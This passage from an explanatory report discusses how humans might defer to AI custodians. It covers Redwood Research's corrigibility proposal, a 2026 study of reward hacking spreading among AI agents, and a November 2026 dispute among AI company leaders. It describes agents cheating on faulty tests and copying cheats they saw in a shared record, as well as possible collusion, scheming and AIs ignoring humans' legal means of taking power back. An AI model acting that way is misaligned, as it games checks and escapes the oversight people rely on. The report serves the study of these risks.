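Two of the essay's safeguards resemble ones for human custodians. Governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators watching for collusion. An early handover could also include a legal process for humans to take power back. By Hurwicz's distinction, this process belongs to the rules as written. In the true game, AIs that ran the police, the army and the courts could ignore it, so humans would be able to take power back only if the AIs were willing to give it up.

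Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes instead that AIs do nearly all the work of managing AI risks, including building their own successors. The AIs would stay *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction, to a group of humans or an institution that humans ultimately run. Humans would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. In this report's terms, AIs would handle the emergencies and human custodians would keep the release authority.

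The plan relies on the first AIs being good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, and on those successors doing the same. Much of the work would be too open-ended for people to check. Redwood Research guesses that, with a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over rivals. But it warns that deferring to AIs in a rush "poses huge risks" and that gaining more time would be much better. It would also prefer to defer to AIs barely capable enough for the job, because more capable ones are more likely to be scheming.

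Corrigible AI would make its human overseers a very valuable target for anyone who wanted to control it. Redwood Research mentions part of the US government as one possible overseer. If an interested party took control of that body, the AIs would carry out a false release. But AIs that could refuse such an order might also refuse a justified one. Corrigible AIs therefore still need human overseers whom somebody else can check.

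### Guards that learn to cheat from one another

AIs could watch one another, as in Hurwicz's ring, but only if one AI's misconduct doesn't spread to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether misconduct spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code designed to pass the test.

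Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated.

In one experiment, catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. The agents may have learned from the record a method that worked on the test, as well as what the system tolerated.

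Honest warnings did more good. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. This makes the first tolerated breach especially dangerous for a ring of AI guardians.

Some results are more encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. Resetting also seemed to help, as Finnveden and colleagues would hope. On a new problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

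All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were also workers rather than guardians assigned to expose others. Even so, nine AI custodians that read one another's decisions may not be nine independent checks. To be more independent, they could vote before seeing the others' votes, run on models from different developers, and start each case with no memory of earlier ones. But without that memory, a custodian can't notice that a colleague has behaved oddly for months.

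### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand over such decisions at all. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, let superintelligent AI make decisions for it. In response, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

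Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). But The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

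The leaders disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since none of them publicly proposed that AI should govern. They also had commercial reasons to reassure people, because they run or help run competing companies and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. The report about views inside Anthropic is therefore more informative than the public statements, though it doesn't establish how many employees hold those views.

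Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do particular jobs. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives his examples of jobs where more freedom for AI could save many lives, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

That line would be hard to draw around a council of custodians. An AI that drafted the proposals, summarized the evidence and audited the votes would only be doing jobs, yet it could settle most questions before the members met. It may be more useful to ask whether people could still reject the AI's advice and manage without it. Anthropic's engineers might find that difficult. According to The Straits Times, the company said Claude had written more than 90% of its code by September and was speeding up development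 of the next model.
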